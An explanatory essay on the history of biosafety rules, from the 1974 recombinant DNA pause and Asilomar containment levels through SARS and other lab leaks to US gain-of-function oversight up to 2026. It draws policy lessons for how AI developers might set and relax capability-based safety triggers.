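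That July, the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists around the world to postpone two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself in bacteria. In their letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1974), they conceded that they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that scientists would have to delay or abandon some worthwhile work. Many scientists protested, but everyone complied, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

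The pause resembled a cannot-rule-out rule, because it was meant to last until someone had evaluated the hazards better or found a way to stop the new DNA from spreading. To plan for its end, Berg's group asked NIH to set up a committee to oversee experiments on the hazards and write guidelines, and called for an international conference early the next year.

A general pause in recombinant DNA research had lasted seven months when about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) reported in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* that most of the work could resume if containment matched the estimated risk as closely as possible. They said protection should be strictest at the beginning and change as scientists learned more.

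The organisers described four levels of containment and assigned experiments to them mainly by the source of the DNA. Random pieces of DNA from mammals and birds needed the second-strictest level, because they were the most likely to contain hidden viruses that could infect people. DNA from frogs, fish and simpler organisms usually needed the level below. From the start, the rules let scientists relax containment for a piece of mammalian DNA once they had characterised it. Some experiments remained off limits, including those with DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, with toxin genes, or with more than ten litres of bacteria that could make a harmful product.

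### Weakened bacteria as containment

Asilomar also popularised the idea of making the bacteria part of the containment. A bacterium that cannot survive outside the laboratory is still fairly safe after a spill, whereas an air filter protects people only while it works and staff use it properly. Berg and colleagues thought such bacteria could make the experiments safer by many orders of magnitude, but insisted that scientists test them rigorously before relying on them.

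NIH adopted both physical and biological containment in its June 1976 guidelines for research it funded. Physical containment ran from P1, an ordinary laboratory, to P4, with airlocks and sealed cabinets. Biological containment ran from EK1 to EK3. EK1 meant using K-12, the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*. For EK2, scientists had to weaken the bacteria so much that at most one cell in 100 million could maintain the foreign DNA outside the laboratory. EK3 required further tests to confirm this. A laboratory could sometimes offset weaker containment of one kind with stronger containment of the other. For random pieces of primate DNA, for instance, it could combine P4 with EK2 or P3 with EK3.

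These requirements also took time to meet. Berg and colleagues had expected suitable bacteria "in the near future", but NIH did not approve the first EK2 strain until late 1976, and experiments that required one had to wait. Rules also differed between countries. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* describes how the European Molecular Biology Organization compared the American guidelines with Britain's and left each country to choose.

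The closest equivalent for AI is the SL5 Task Force's proposed chips, which would leave a thief with unusable weights.

### A test of the worst case

The rules made it harder to find out whether they were necessary. *Trust in Science* quotes Philippe Kourilsky, who attended Asilomar, asking how anyone could determine the real hazard without experimenting and taking at least a minimum of risk.

Wallace Rowe, Malcolm Martin, Mark Israel and colleagues at NIH put the complete DNA of polyoma, a mouse virus, into weakened *E. coli* and gave the bacteria to mice. Polyoma infects mice very easily and can cause tumours in newborn rodents, but is not known to harm people. The experiment closely matched one scenario feared in the 1974 letter, that a gut bacterium might spread the DNA of a tumour virus. The researchers worked under P4 conditions in case the fear was justified.

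The researchers published the results in 1979. Mice that swallowed or were injected with bacteria carrying the viral DNA did not become infected. Some forms of the purified DNA could still infect mice, for example after they had cut the viral DNA free from the bacterial DNA, so the viral DNA still worked.

A clean result like this is worth more when the test would probably have exposed a real danger. Suppose, with invented numbers, that scientists think there is a 10% chance that a kind of experiment is dangerous, and that their test would detect the danger nine times out of ten. If the test finds nothing, the probability of danger falls to

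(0.1 × 0.1) / (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9) ≈ 1.1%.

In the earlier example, where the break-even probability was 5%, this would justify relaxing the precautions. If the test would detect only half of real dangers, a clean result would leave the probability of danger at about 5.3%, so the precautions should stay. Polyoma made a good test because even a small amount of virus would have infected the mice. But Rowe and his colleagues tested one virus in one species of bacterium, so their result was much weaker evidence about toxin genes or other bacteria.

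In June 1977 specialists in infectious disease meeting in Falmouth, Massachusetts, also concluded that scientists could not turn K-12 into an epidemic pathogen by inserting foreign DNA. NIH then relaxed its guidelines in steps. A revision that took effect in January 1979 exempted some experiments and lowered the required containment for many others. A year later, most experiments with K-12 needed only P1, and further revisions exempted most of those.

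NIH could make these changes fairly easily because it had written the guidelines itself and had a standing committee to recommend revisions. If Congress had put recombinant DNA rules into law, as it considered doing in 1977, each relaxation might have taken longer.

### Whether the early caution was a mistake

Some of the postponed experiments took years to go ahead. Hager, Chang and colleagues reported copying the DNA of a rodent tumour virus in an approved EK2 strain in *Molecular cloning of the Harvey sarcoma virus closed circular DNA intermediates* (September 1979). Five years earlier, Berg's group had asked scientists to postpone this kind of experiment. The rules caused only part of the delay, because the methods were still primitive in 1974. But the delay affected important work, since this virus carries a version of HRAS, a gene that researchers later found mutated in human cancers.

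Other delays were shorter. In 1977 a team at the University of California, San Francisco, first put the rat insulin gene into bacteria using a plasmid, a small ring of DNA. NIH had not yet certified that plasmid, so the team destroyed the bacteria, repeated the work with a certified one, and published the same year. In 1982 American regulators approved human insulin made by bacteria, nine years after scientists first copied recombinant DNA in a living cell.

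James Watson, who helped discover the structure of DNA, signed the 1974 letter and later regretted it. Most of the experiments did turn out to pose negligible danger, but it is unfair to judge the decision by facts nobody had at the time. In 1974 no one knew what a tumour virus's DNA would do inside a gut bacterium, and no one could have recalled such a bacterium once it had spread. A seven-month pause was a small loss by comparison, so even a small probability of danger could justify it.

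The later restrictions are harder to defend. By mid-1977 specialists had good reason to think K-12 was safe, but scientists waited another two and a half years before most of the work could move to P1. Authorities were similarly slow to relax the rules for the COVID-19 virus. In both cases, the delay in relaxing the rules caused more of the avoidable burden than the strict initial rules did.

NIH still requires special approval for certain experiments that would make dangerous microbes resistant to the drugs doctors use against them, and for copying the genes of the most potent toxins. These experiments overlap with the first type that Berg's group wanted to postpone.

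### An unknown virus in Marburg

In one case of under-reaction, nobody knew there was anything to contain. In August 1967, laboratory workers in Marburg and Frankfurt, West Germany, and in Belgrade, Yugoslavia, began to fall ill with a severe fever. They had been handling African green monkeys from Uganda, whose kidney cells they used to make polio vaccine. *Forty-Five Years of Marburg Virus Research* counts 31 patients at the time, seven of whom died. Twenty-five had caught the disease from the monkeys or their tissue, and six from other people.

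Scientists identified a new virus as the cause unusually quickly, in less than three months. But the laboratories could stop the outbreak without knowing the cause. According to *Increasing Occurrence of Marburg Virus Outbreaks in Africa*, it ended when they suspended work with the monkeys.

The scientists who then studied Marburg virus also lacked suitable facilities. The CDC borrowed a mobile laboratory from NIH and set it up in a parking lot (Henry and Murphy, 2017, *Etymologia*). The mobile laboratory provided a little more protection than today's BSL-2, but laboratories now handle the virus at BSL-4.

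A rule that tightened containment based on tests of the virus could not have protected the first patients, because nobody knew the virus existed. Strict containment by default for fresh tissue from imported animals might have protected them. Green monkeys that researchers later infected deliberately died within 12 days, so a few weeks of quarantine might also have revealed the infection before anyone dissected the imported animals.

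### SARS in Singapore, Taipei and Beijing

By the time the SARS epidemic ended in July 2003, it had infected more than 8,000 people and killed 774, so scientists working with the virus knew it was dangerous. Laboratories still became the main source of new infections. *Laboratory Diagnosis of Four Recent Sporadic Cases of Community-acquired SARS* counts 17 confirmed infections after the epidemic, 13 of them from laboratory accidents. Six of those 13 patients were laboratory workers, and the other seven caught the disease from someone else in the outbreak.

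The first accident happened in Singapore, at a laboratory that specialised in insect-borne diseases such as dengue. During the epidemic, the laboratory agreed to grow live SARS virus for researchers developing diagnostic tests, according to Singapore's Ministry of the Environment and National Environment Agency's *ENV/NEA Statement On Report Of The Review Panel* (2003). A doctoral student working there on West Nile virus caught SARS. WHO's *SARS case in Singapore linked to accidental laboratory contamination* (2003) reports that SARS virus had contaminated the student's samples, and that investigators found both viruses in one of them.

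The laboratory had BSL-3 facilities, the level WHO recommended for growing the virus, but its staff had not followed safe procedures. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* (Dhawan, Pan-ngum and colleagues, 2026) adds that the laboratory had defective equipment and poor records, and that the student had too little training for BSL-3 work. The student infected nobody else. According to *The Review Panel On New SARS Case And Biosafety* (Singapore Ministry of Health, 2003), the investigators also reviewed Singapore's three BSL-3 laboratories and found that their construction and practices varied widely. They recommended certification, regular audits and better training.

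In December 2003 a scientist caught SARS at a military laboratory in Taipei that had BSL-4 facilities, one level above what the virus required. The Associated Press reported investigators' preliminary finding that a torn waste bag had leaked, and that the scientist probably thought the virus in it was no longer active. The scientist flew to a conference in Singapore the next day, developed a fever after returning, and stayed at home for six days before going to hospital. Nobody else fell ill. Inspectors found traces of the virus on a spray bottle and a light switch in the laboratory. Dhawan and colleagues report that WHO investigators found staff working shifts of 12 to 14 hours with no procedure for reporting accidents.

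WHO warned at the time that laboratories might now pose the greatest risk of SARS, UN News reported in *WHO urges precautions in labs after worker in Taiwan, China, gets SARS*. The worst accident came a few months later, at the National Institute of Virology in Beijing. A graduate student there developed a fever on 25 March 2004. She infected her mother, who died, and a nurse, who infected five more people. Doctors took about four weeks to diagnose the student, and in that time she travelled home by train.

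Liang, Zhao and colleagues (2006), in *Severe Acute Respiratory Syndrome*, counted 11 cases, including a colleague who fell ill in April and two others who fell ill in February but were identified only later. Health authorities quarantined 747 people in Beijing and 115 in Anhui province.

The student worked on a different virus and had not entered the BSL-3 laboratory that year. Staff there had treated live SARS virus with detergents for 30 minutes and then sent it to an ordinary laboratory for experiments. They assumed this had killed the virus, but nobody had tested whether the treatment worked. Infection Control Today's *Investigation into China's Recent SARS Outbreak Yields Important Lessons* (2004), which carries WHO's statement, calls this the most likely cause but notes that investigators could not exclude others. Zhang's *Officials punished for SARS virus leak* (2004) reports that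 five officials lost their posts, including the director of China's disease control centre.

In 1955, Cutter Laboratories in California failed to kill all the virus in some batches of polio vaccine. Dhawan and colleagues count 164 people severely paralyzed and ten dead. Berg and colleagues later warned scientists at Asilomar to test weakened bacteria before relying on them, and the same advice applies to a virus that someone believes is dead.

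### The influenza virus that came back

H1N1 influenza disappeared from people in 1957 and returned 20 years later. Scientists first isolated it in northern China in May or June 1977, and it soon spread around the world. It mostly infected people under about 20, who had no immunity because they had never been exposed to it. Most of them had a mild illness, but older people also died, and Dhawan and colleagues note that estimates of total deaths vary widely.

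*The Growing Phenomenon of 'Frozen' Virus Genome Sequences* explains why scientists suspect human involvement. Influenza viruses change constantly as they spread, but this one's genes were almost identical to those of strains from 1950, so it had probably spent most of the intervening years in a freezer.

How the virus got out is less certain. Rozo and Gronvall (2015) wrote *The reemergent 1977 H1N1 strain and the gain-of-function debate* during the American funding pause on gain-of-function research that began in 2014, when opponents of that research were citing 1977 as a laboratory accident. They agreed that the epidemic was probably not natural but pointed out several possible explanations, including a deliberate release. Dhawan and colleagues favour an accident during vaccine work. Some samples grew poorly at higher temperatures, a property that scientists select for when they weaken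 influenza viruses to make live vaccines. Chinese and Soviet virologists denied that the virus had escaped from a laboratory, and nobody has publicly identified a particular accident or trial as the source.

Uncertainty about how the epidemic began limits what we can learn from it. Stricter laboratory containment could have prevented an accidental escape, but it would have made no difference if researchers gave volunteers a live vaccine that spread to others. It also might not have stopped a government from releasing the virus on purpose.

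Experts had foreseen something similar. *Influenza Pandemic Periodicity, Virus Recycling, and the Art of Risk Assessment* (2005) recounts that a WHO meeting in April 1976 urged extreme caution with live vaccines made from another H1N1 strain, because they might spread to people or animals without immunity. The participants had heard that several researchers planned to develop such vaccines. Their recommendation did not require anyone to stop.

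The same article describes a near miss in 2005, when laboratories in 18 countries received samples of H2N2 influenza by mistake in kits for checking the quality of their tests. H2N2 had disappeared from people in 1968, so nobody born since then had immunity. The CDC and WHO told the laboratories to destroy the samples, and three weeks later recommended higher biosafety levels for the virus. H2N2 had become more dangerous to release because fewer people were immune each year, so a laboratory that never reviewed its containment could have had adequate protection in 1965 and far too little by 2005.

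### Which failures a better trigger could have prevented

In some of these cases, people set the containment level too low. In others, they chose the right level but maintained it badly, and in Marburg they did not recognise the hazard at all.

| Accident | Main failure | People who fell ill | What might have prevented it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marburg virus, 1967 | Hazard not recognised | 31, of whom 7 died | Quarantine and strict handling for all newly imported monkeys |
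| H1N1 influenza, 1977, if it escaped from a laboratory | Level probably too low | A worldwide epidemic; deaths uncertain | Stricter containment as immunity declined |
| SARS, Singapore, 2003 | Right level, badly maintained | 1 | Training and inspections |
| SARS, Taipei, 2003 | More than the required level, badly maintained | 1 | Shorter shifts and a procedure for spills |
| SARS, Beijing, 2004 | Level too low for virus that was still alive | 11, of whom 1 died | A test before the virus left BSL-3 |

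A better trigger would have helped most in Beijing. The institute had the right laboratory for live SARS virus, but its staff lowered protection because they assumed the virus was no longer live. A cannot-rule-out rule would have required them to treat each batch as live until a test showed otherwise. If the investigators were right about the cause, this would have prevented 11 of the 13 SARS infections that came from laboratories after the epidemic. Setting a condition for lowering protection is therefore as important as setting one for raising it.

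A trigger based on incidents might also have worked. Two people from the same laboratory had SARS-like illnesses in February, and Dhawan and colleagues report that both went to hospital. If the institute had stopped the experiments until doctors had diagnosed them, the student who fell ill in March might not have been exposed. In 1975, Berg and colleagues had recommended regular health checks for laboratory staff, including blood tests.

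A trigger could have done little in Singapore and Taipei, because the laboratories already had the required level of containment or better. The same is true of a 2007 leak at Pirbright in England, the only British site authorised to store foot-and-mouth virus. The virus escaped through a damaged waste pipe that people on the site knew about but had not repaired. According to Dhawan and colleagues, the authorities culled 1,578 animals and the outbreak cost an estimated £200 million. An organisation that pays for a high level of protection can get much less if maintenance is poor.

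The Singapore accident also shows how a sudden escalation can go wrong. The laboratory began working with a much more dangerous virus during an emergency, and its practices did not keep up. An AI developer that rushed to a higher security level after an alarming test could likewise put new controls in place before training staff or checking that the controls worked.

### Accidents and experiments that nobody counts

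The records of deaths from under-reaction and of months of research lost to over-reaction are both incomplete, so comparing them is not enough to conclude that biology should always have been stricter.

Dhawan and colleagues list 70 reported laboratory leaks since 1901, of which 56 (80%) infected people in the community. The share of all leaks that reach the public can't be inferred from this list, because a leak that infects nobody outside the laboratory is much less likely to be noticed and listed.

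Even infections among staff often go unreported. *Effective methods for the inactivation of Francisella tularensis* cites a count of 4,079 laboratory infections and 168 deaths between 1930 and 1978. Siengsanan-Lamont and Blacksell (2018), in *A Review of Laboratory-Acquired Infections in the Asia-Pacific*, found only 27 published reports from the region between 1982 and 2016. Safety probably improved between the two periods, but so large a difference is hard to explain unless infections went unreported.

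Successful containment leaves even less evidence. If a safety cabinet catches a spray of virus, nobody falls ill and there is usually nothing to investigate. Years without an accident could mean that the cabinet worked or that it was unnecessary, but critics can cite them as proof that it was unnecessary. The polyoma experiment was so useful because the researchers deliberately created the conditions people feared and looked for the harm, instead of relying on a clean safety record.

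The harm from over-reaction is also hard to see. Berg's group expected scientists to abandon some worthwhile experiments, but no one can list the discoveries those experiments would have produced. A student who chose another subject in 1976 because the nearest P3 laboratory was full would not appear in any count of delayed projects. The published examples are mostly experiments that went ahead in the end, so they understate how much the rules held back research.

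Visible accidents also influence policy more than the costs of outdated rules do. WHO's *Biorisk management* credits the SARS infections in Singapore, Taipei and Beijing with prompting countries to improve their biosafety rules. No similar event draws attention to a rule that is no longer needed. Regulators could partly correct this imbalance by requiring laboratories to report near misses as well as infections, and by asking scientists which experiments they had dropped because of containment rules. They could also set a review date for each strict requirement, when someone would have to justify keeping it.

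## What gain-of-function review shows about triggers based on expected results

In gain-of-function research, scientists give an organism new or stronger properties. US rules for this research, and particularly for experiments that might make a pathogen deadlier or easier to catch, depend on what scientists expect an experiment to produce. Most biosafety rules depend instead on what scientists know about an organism they already have. Officials reviewing gain-of-function research have to decide before the work starts, when the dangerous organism does not yet exist. An AI developer is in much the same position when it chooses how to protect a model it has not trained, as Anthropic was when it declared a threshold met because of the progress it expected.

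### Bird flu in ferrets

The H5N1 bird flu virus sometimes infects people but does not spread easily between them. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, the virologists Ron Fouchier and Yoshihiro Kawaoka separately submitted papers in 2011 on how to make strains that could spread between mammals. Both teams had altered the virus until it passed through the air between ferrets, whose airways resemble ours. *High Risk Research* (2026), a report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, describes the main argument for the work, which is that the experiments identified mutations that could let H5N1 evolve in nature into a virus that spreads more easily among people. The main arguments against such work are that an altered virus could escape and that someone could misuse the published methods.

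A federal advisory board, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), first recommended publishing the papers with some details removed. According to Undark's *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work* (2024), this compromise was unworkable, and the board had to choose between full publication and none. Both papers came out in 2012. The viruses already existed when the board reviewed the papers, so its advice could affect only who learned how to make them.

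Akst's *Moratorium on Gain-of-Function Research* notes that the experiments also led to a moratorium on H5N1 research that lasted about a year. In February 2013 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which includes NIH and the CDC, moved the review to an earlier stage. Medical Xpress' *US government to announce new policies for dual use research* (2013) describes an extra check before HHS funded any project "anticipated to generate" highly pathogenic bird flu viruses that mammals could spread through respiratory droplets. This trigger was narrow but fairly clear, because it named one group of viruses and one new property.

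### The funding pause of 2014

On 17 October 2014 the government went much further and stopped releasing new money for projects that "may be reasonably anticipated" to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals, according to the HHS announcement. In its answers to researchers' questions, HHS said the pause covered every influenza virus, not only the most dangerous strains. The government also asked scientists already doing such experiments to stop, which left many unsure how to proceed, according to Scientific American's *U.S. Suspends Risky Disease Research*.

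NIH's *Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects* gives a series of accidents at government laboratories as the reason for the pause. No new gain-of-function result had prompted it. GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2023) describes two of the accidents. In June 2014, CDC staff sent another laboratory anthrax bacteria that they wrongly believed were dead, and in July, staff of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) found forgotten vials of smallpox virus in a cold room. Neither accident involved the viruses covered by the pause, but they made an escape of an altered virus seem more likely. Pausing gain-of-function work did nothing to fix the careless handling that had caused the accidents.

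NIH identified 21 projects that included experiments covered by the pause, and later exempted some of them. HHS has published the outcomes for two. Both had received funding in 2013, and during the pause their scientists used the money for other research under the same awards. HHS reviewed the original plans in 2018 and found them acceptable with changes, and the funding was released in 2019. The scientists had waited more than four years to do experiments that the government eventually approved. The reviewers did ask for changes to reduce the risks and increase the benefits, but a review of two projects need not take that long.

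The pause lasted so long because the government had said it would end when a new policy was adopted but had set no date. BioCentury's *U.S. calls pathogen research timeout* (2014) reported that officials expected to finish in 2015. NIH commissioned an independent study of the risks and benefits, and NSABB drew up recommendations. In May 2016 the board concluded that only a small subset of gain-of-function research was risky enough to need extra review. The White House science office turned this into guidance in January 2017. The Congressional Research Service (2025) explains that an agency could then support some of this research again if it set up the kind of review the guidance described. HHS did not publish its own review process until that December, and NIH lifted the pause in response, Feedstuffs reported. The whole category had stayed paused for about a year and a half after the board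 found that most of it did not need extra oversight.

### How the 2017 trigger worked

HHS's *Framework for Guiding Funding Decisions about Proposed Research* (2017) applied to "enhanced potential pandemic pathogens". A potential pandemic pathogen had to be likely to spread widely and uncontrollably among people and likely to cause serious illness or death. It was enhanced if someone had increased its ability to spread or cause disease. Pathogens found in nature did not count, however dangerous. Pathogens modified during surveillance, such as sampling and sequencing viruses, or during vaccine work, such as growing strains that multiply quickly, did not count either.

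A proposal first went through ordinary scientific review. If an agency was considering funding it, staff had to judge whether it was "reasonably anticipated to create, transfer, or use" an enhanced pathogen. Staff had to refer any such proposal to HHS, where specialists in fields such as biosafety, law, ethics and public health examined it.

The specialists applied eight criteria. For example, the benefits had to justify the risks, and there had to be no safer method that could answer the same question equally well. The laboratory also had to show that it could work safely and respond quickly to an accident. If a project failed any of the criteria, the specialists had to recommend against funding it. Otherwise they could recommend approval, with or without conditions such as stricter containment, a different experimental design, or tests of whether existing drugs worked against the new pathogen.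 The agency that had referred the project then made the final decision.

HHS had also planned how to relax the rule. HHS and the White House science office could jointly decide, after consulting other departments, that a particular pathogen no longer needed this review.

### How likely is "reasonably anticipated"?

HHS never set a standard for "reasonably anticipated". One expert told GAO that the phrase could mean "more likely than not" to some people and "certain" to others. NIH officials considered the criteria clear, while HHS and CDC officials conceded that they were open to interpretation. The National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), the part of NIH most involved in this research, had instructed its own staff in writing to include doubtful cases. GAO recommended a common standard in January 2023, but HHS had not adopted one by December 2025.

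A numerical example shows how much the reading can change the outcome. Suppose a laboratory plans ten experiments, each with an independent 7% chance of producing an enhanced pathogen. The chance that at least one of them does so is

1 − 0.93^10 ≈ 52%.

An official who takes the phrase to mean "more likely than not" would refer none of the experiments if they judged each one separately, but would refer the whole project if they judged all ten together. If the break-even probability were 5%, as in the earlier example, even one of these experiments would justify precautions.

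A developer that wants to act on forecasts therefore needs to state a probability and what it applies to, such as a single training run or every model it plans to build in the next year. If it looks only at single runs, it could find each one unlikely to be dangerous even as the chance that at least one is dangerous grows.

### Four projects in seven years

Only four projects ever reached the HHS review group, all of them through NIAID.

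| Referred | Research | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | How H7N9 bird flu becomes able to spread through the air | Accepted with changes |
| 2018 | How bird flu viruses spread among mammals | Accepted with changes |
| 2019 | Part of a network of influenza research centres | Work on enhanced pathogens not accepted; the rest funded |
| 2024 | Not made public | Not accepted; nothing funded |

The group did not approve every project as submitted, but the official accounts of the 2019 project differ. HHS now lists the project's work on enhanced pathogens as unacceptable as proposed. GAO wrote in 2023 that the group had found the project acceptable with extra precautions, and that NIH funded it after the researchers switched to other methods. Outsiders cannot resolve the difference because HHS does not publish its deliberations.

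NIH told GAO that between December 2017 and June 2024 it supported 200 to 300 proposals and projects a year on the agents covered by its rules for "dual-use" research, meaning research that people could misuse to cause harm. Four is a small number by comparison, but the comparison can't show how many projects NIH should have referred, because those rules cover agents such as Ebola virus whether or not anyone plans to enhance them.

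One possible explanation is that such experiments are rare. The CDC told GAO that it did not typically fund them, and the FDA had never done so. Another is that researchers changed their plans before a referral. NIAID let them choose between undergoing HHS review, removing or changing the work that required it, and submitting a new proposal. If many changed their work, the rule had a much larger effect than the four reviews suggest. Whether that effect was a benefit or a loss would depend on whether the abandoned experiments were dangerous.

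A third explanation is that the definition was too narrow. NIH funded the EcoHealth Alliance, a research organisation, to study the danger from bat coronaviruses related to SARS. NIH officials told GAO that the 2017 rules did not cover the grant because nobody had shown that the new bat viruses could infect people, so the viruses did not qualify as potential pandemic pathogens. NIH also did not expect the experiments to make the viruses more dangerous to humans. A rule that requires evidence of danger in the original virus can miss an experiment meant to find out whether that virus is dangerous.

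When the researchers reported that they had built hybrid SARS-like viruses, NIH added another safeguard to the grant, requiring them to stop work on any hybrid whose growth increased by more than a set amount. This trigger depended on a measurement, so it could catch a result nobody had expected. An AI developer could similarly set scores at which it would stop a training run, even if it had forecast that the run would be safe.

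Critics of weak oversight favour a fourth explanation, that the agencies referring projects also wanted to fund them. The HHS group could review only the projects that agencies referred. A committee checked the judgements of NIAID's program officers, which gave some protection against bias, but the committee was also part of NIAID. GAO could not rule out that projects had gone unreferred, but it did not identify any that NIAID had improperly withheld.

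### From extra review to a ban

The COVID-19 pandemic showed another limit of the 2017 definition, which required a pathogen to be both highly transmissible and highly virulent. The COVID-19 virus caused a global disaster while killing only a small share of the people it infected. Zimmer and Mueller (2023) reported that NSABB began discussing changes in January 2020 but put them aside to focus on the pandemic. According to Zimmer and Mueller (2022), NSABB proposed in 2022 to extend review beyond pathogens with high fatality rates.

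In May 2024, the White House science office issued a policy that covered more experiments than the old rules but fewer than officials had proposed a year earlier. Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) attributes the policy to the pandemic and to concern about American-funded experiments on bat viruses in Wuhan. The origin of the pandemic remains disputed, so the policy was a response to a possible but unproven laboratory accident. Zimmer and Mueller (2024) reported that the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted tighter control, gave the policy an A minus. He found it much clearer than the old rules but was disappointed by how little the public would learn about risky projects.

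A year later, in May 2025, President Trump ordered a stronger policy and, in the meantime, a suspension of federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research". NIH suspended projects in June. About 40 were suspended, roughly half of them on tuberculosis, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report on the new rules. The replacement policy, the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), appeared on 20 July 2026, more than 14 months after the order.

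The new policy lists seven outcomes, including making a pathogen more harmful, helping it spread, making it resist treatment and recreating an extinct one. HHS used nearly the same list in 2017 to identify projects for closer review. The government now refuses to fund research that aims at or achieves one of these outcomes, or has a "substantial risk" of doing so, if the result could seriously harm society. Research that merely might produce one needs a favourable review first.

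| Year | What sets off the rule | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | The project is anticipated to produce highly pathogenic bird flu that spreads between mammals | Extra review before funding |
| 2014 | It is reasonably anticipated to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or transmissible | No new funding during the pause |
| 2017 | It is reasonably anticipated to create, transfer or use an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen | Review by HHS |
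| 2026 | It has a "non-trivial likelihood" of one of seven outcomes, and serious harm is possible | Review by an independent board |
| 2026 | It seeks, achieves or has a "substantial risk" of such an outcome, and serious harm is possible | No federal funding |

The policy explains "non-trivial likelihood" fairly well. Experts should generally expect that the outcome could happen, but they need not be confident that it will. An outcome that is technically possible but highly unlikely does not count. But the policy does not define "substantial risk", the phrase that separates research that needs a review from research that loses all federal funding.

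A vague trigger does less harm when it leads only to a review. If an official refers a harmless project by mistake, scientists lose some time but can then continue, whereas a ban would end the project. By the break-even rule, an AI developer might likewise restrict access to a model's weights if there is a small chance that the model will be dangerous, but cancel a training run only if the chance is greater.

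### Where the rules stand in late 2026

The scientist who leads a project must now assess it first and state in writing whether it meets either definition, and their institution must certify the application. If the work might produce one of the seven outcomes, the scientist and a local committee of at least five experts write an analysis of its risks and benefits. The funding agency checks the scientist's statement and sends projects that need review to the independent board, which should normally give its recommendation within 90 days. In a declared emergency, or when the research is critical to national security, officials can request a review that takes no more than 30 days.

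The rules also cover unexpected results. If a project turns out to meet the definition of banned research, the scientist must stop at once and notify the funding agency within 24 hours. A scientist or institution that fails to recognise and report such a result can lose up to five years of federal life-science funding.

The government was supposed to set up the board by 18 October 2026. Funding agencies had until 17 November to issue guidance, although another passage of the policy gives departments until 16 January 2027. NIH's latest known notice, *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (28 July 2026), keeps the suspended projects on hold until both the guidance and the board are in place. If that takes until January, the projects suspended in June 2025 will have waited about a year and a half for a review to begin.

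### The case that the rules are too strict

Critics argue that the new definitions catch research that could not start a pandemic. Tuberculosis, the subject of many suspended projects, spreads slowly and is treatable. The Chinese news site Huxiu also reports that some of the suspended work was on antibodies and had no direct connection to a pathogen. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins University, thinks the policy is meant to discourage all research on infectious disease.

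The 2017 rules excluded surveillance and vaccine work by name. The 2026 policy says only that it does not prohibit the development of essential medical products and countermeasures, so a scientist who collects viruses from wild animals can be less certain of being exempt. The American Society for Microbiology warned that shutting down the categories covered by the policy would make it harder to respond to future outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*.

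Experts also disagree about the value of the lost research. Of eight experts GAO interviewed, seven thought this type of research had advanced knowledge of pathogens, though one of the seven called the advances incremental. The eight split evenly on whether it had helped produce vaccines or treatments. Some of the disagreement was about what counts as a benefit, since supporters counted knowledge that other scientists later used to design a vaccine, while some critics counted only experiments that led directly to one.

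Critics say the rules also drive researchers out of the field. That is plausible, because a young scientist may not want to build a career on experiments that the government could stop for years. But the public list of four projects is not enough to confirm this, because it omits proposals that scientists withdrew or never wrote.

### The case that oversight is too weak

Supporters of tighter control can reply that the experiments they worry about could cause a pandemic, so missing one could do far more damage than stopping dozens of harmless projects. None of the literature GAO reviewed identified an outbreak that had definitely come from this research, but a clean record is possible even when the risk is substantial. To use invented numbers, if the risk of an escape were 3% per project-year, laboratories would still have about a 5% chance of completing 100 project-years without one.

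Their other main complaint is that the rules' reach depends on federal funding. In 2022 researchers at Boston University combined two strains of the COVID-19 virus, and the university argued that the rules did not apply because the study was not federally funded, according to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Questions grow over rules governing risky pathogen research*. White House officials could not tell GAO how much research on enhanced pathogens is privately funded. The 2026 policy requires institutions that receive federal life-science funding to report risky work funded by other sources. It only encourages institutions without such funding to follow similar procedures, and leaves stronger control of private research to a working group and possible new laws.

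The same Boston study shows why a fixed list of dangerous organisms would not solve the problem. In April 2021 an official at another institution voluntarily told the CDC about planned work that could enhance the COVID-19 virus. Seven months later the CDC added hybrids of that virus and the first SARS virus to its list of select agents. The Boston hybrid did not qualify because it contained no material from the first SARS virus. A list is easy to apply but covers only the combinations someone has thought of. A rule based on expected results can cover new ones, but people will argue more about what to expect.

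Lipsitch, who supports stricter control, thinks the 2026 rules could be "too permissive" or "too restrictive" depending on how agencies apply them (Society of Environmental Journalists, *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*). The two sets of critics therefore agree at least that the wording is a problem.

### Lessons for AI triggers

The best-supported lesson is to define the outcome precisely, since even officials in the same department disagreed about the 2017 wording. An AI developer's trigger would invite the same disagreement if it referred only to "a model with dangerous biological abilities." A better trigger would specify a task, how much the model would have to help a novice with it, and how likely that help must be before the developer raises security. But a precise definition can exclude too much, as the treatment of bat coronaviruses showed, so the developer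 should also set a threshold at which unexpected test results lead to a review.

The argument that people with an interest in a project shouldn't make the first judgement about it rests mainly on inference. A funder might plausibly hesitate to refer research it wants to support, but nobody has publicly shown that this kept a dangerous project from review. The 2026 policy even gives the first judgement to the scientist applying for funding. It tries to compensate with checks by the funding agency and random audits of up to 25% of the statements that a project is not dangerous.

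If the board audits the full 25%, it has a 68% chance of examining at least one of four false statements made by a laboratory. But 25% is an upper limit, so the board could audit far fewer. These audits would provide the first good evidence of how often interested parties get the judgement wrong. AI companies could produce similar evidence by letting an outside evaluator randomly pick some of the models they have judged to be below a threshold and repeat the assessment.

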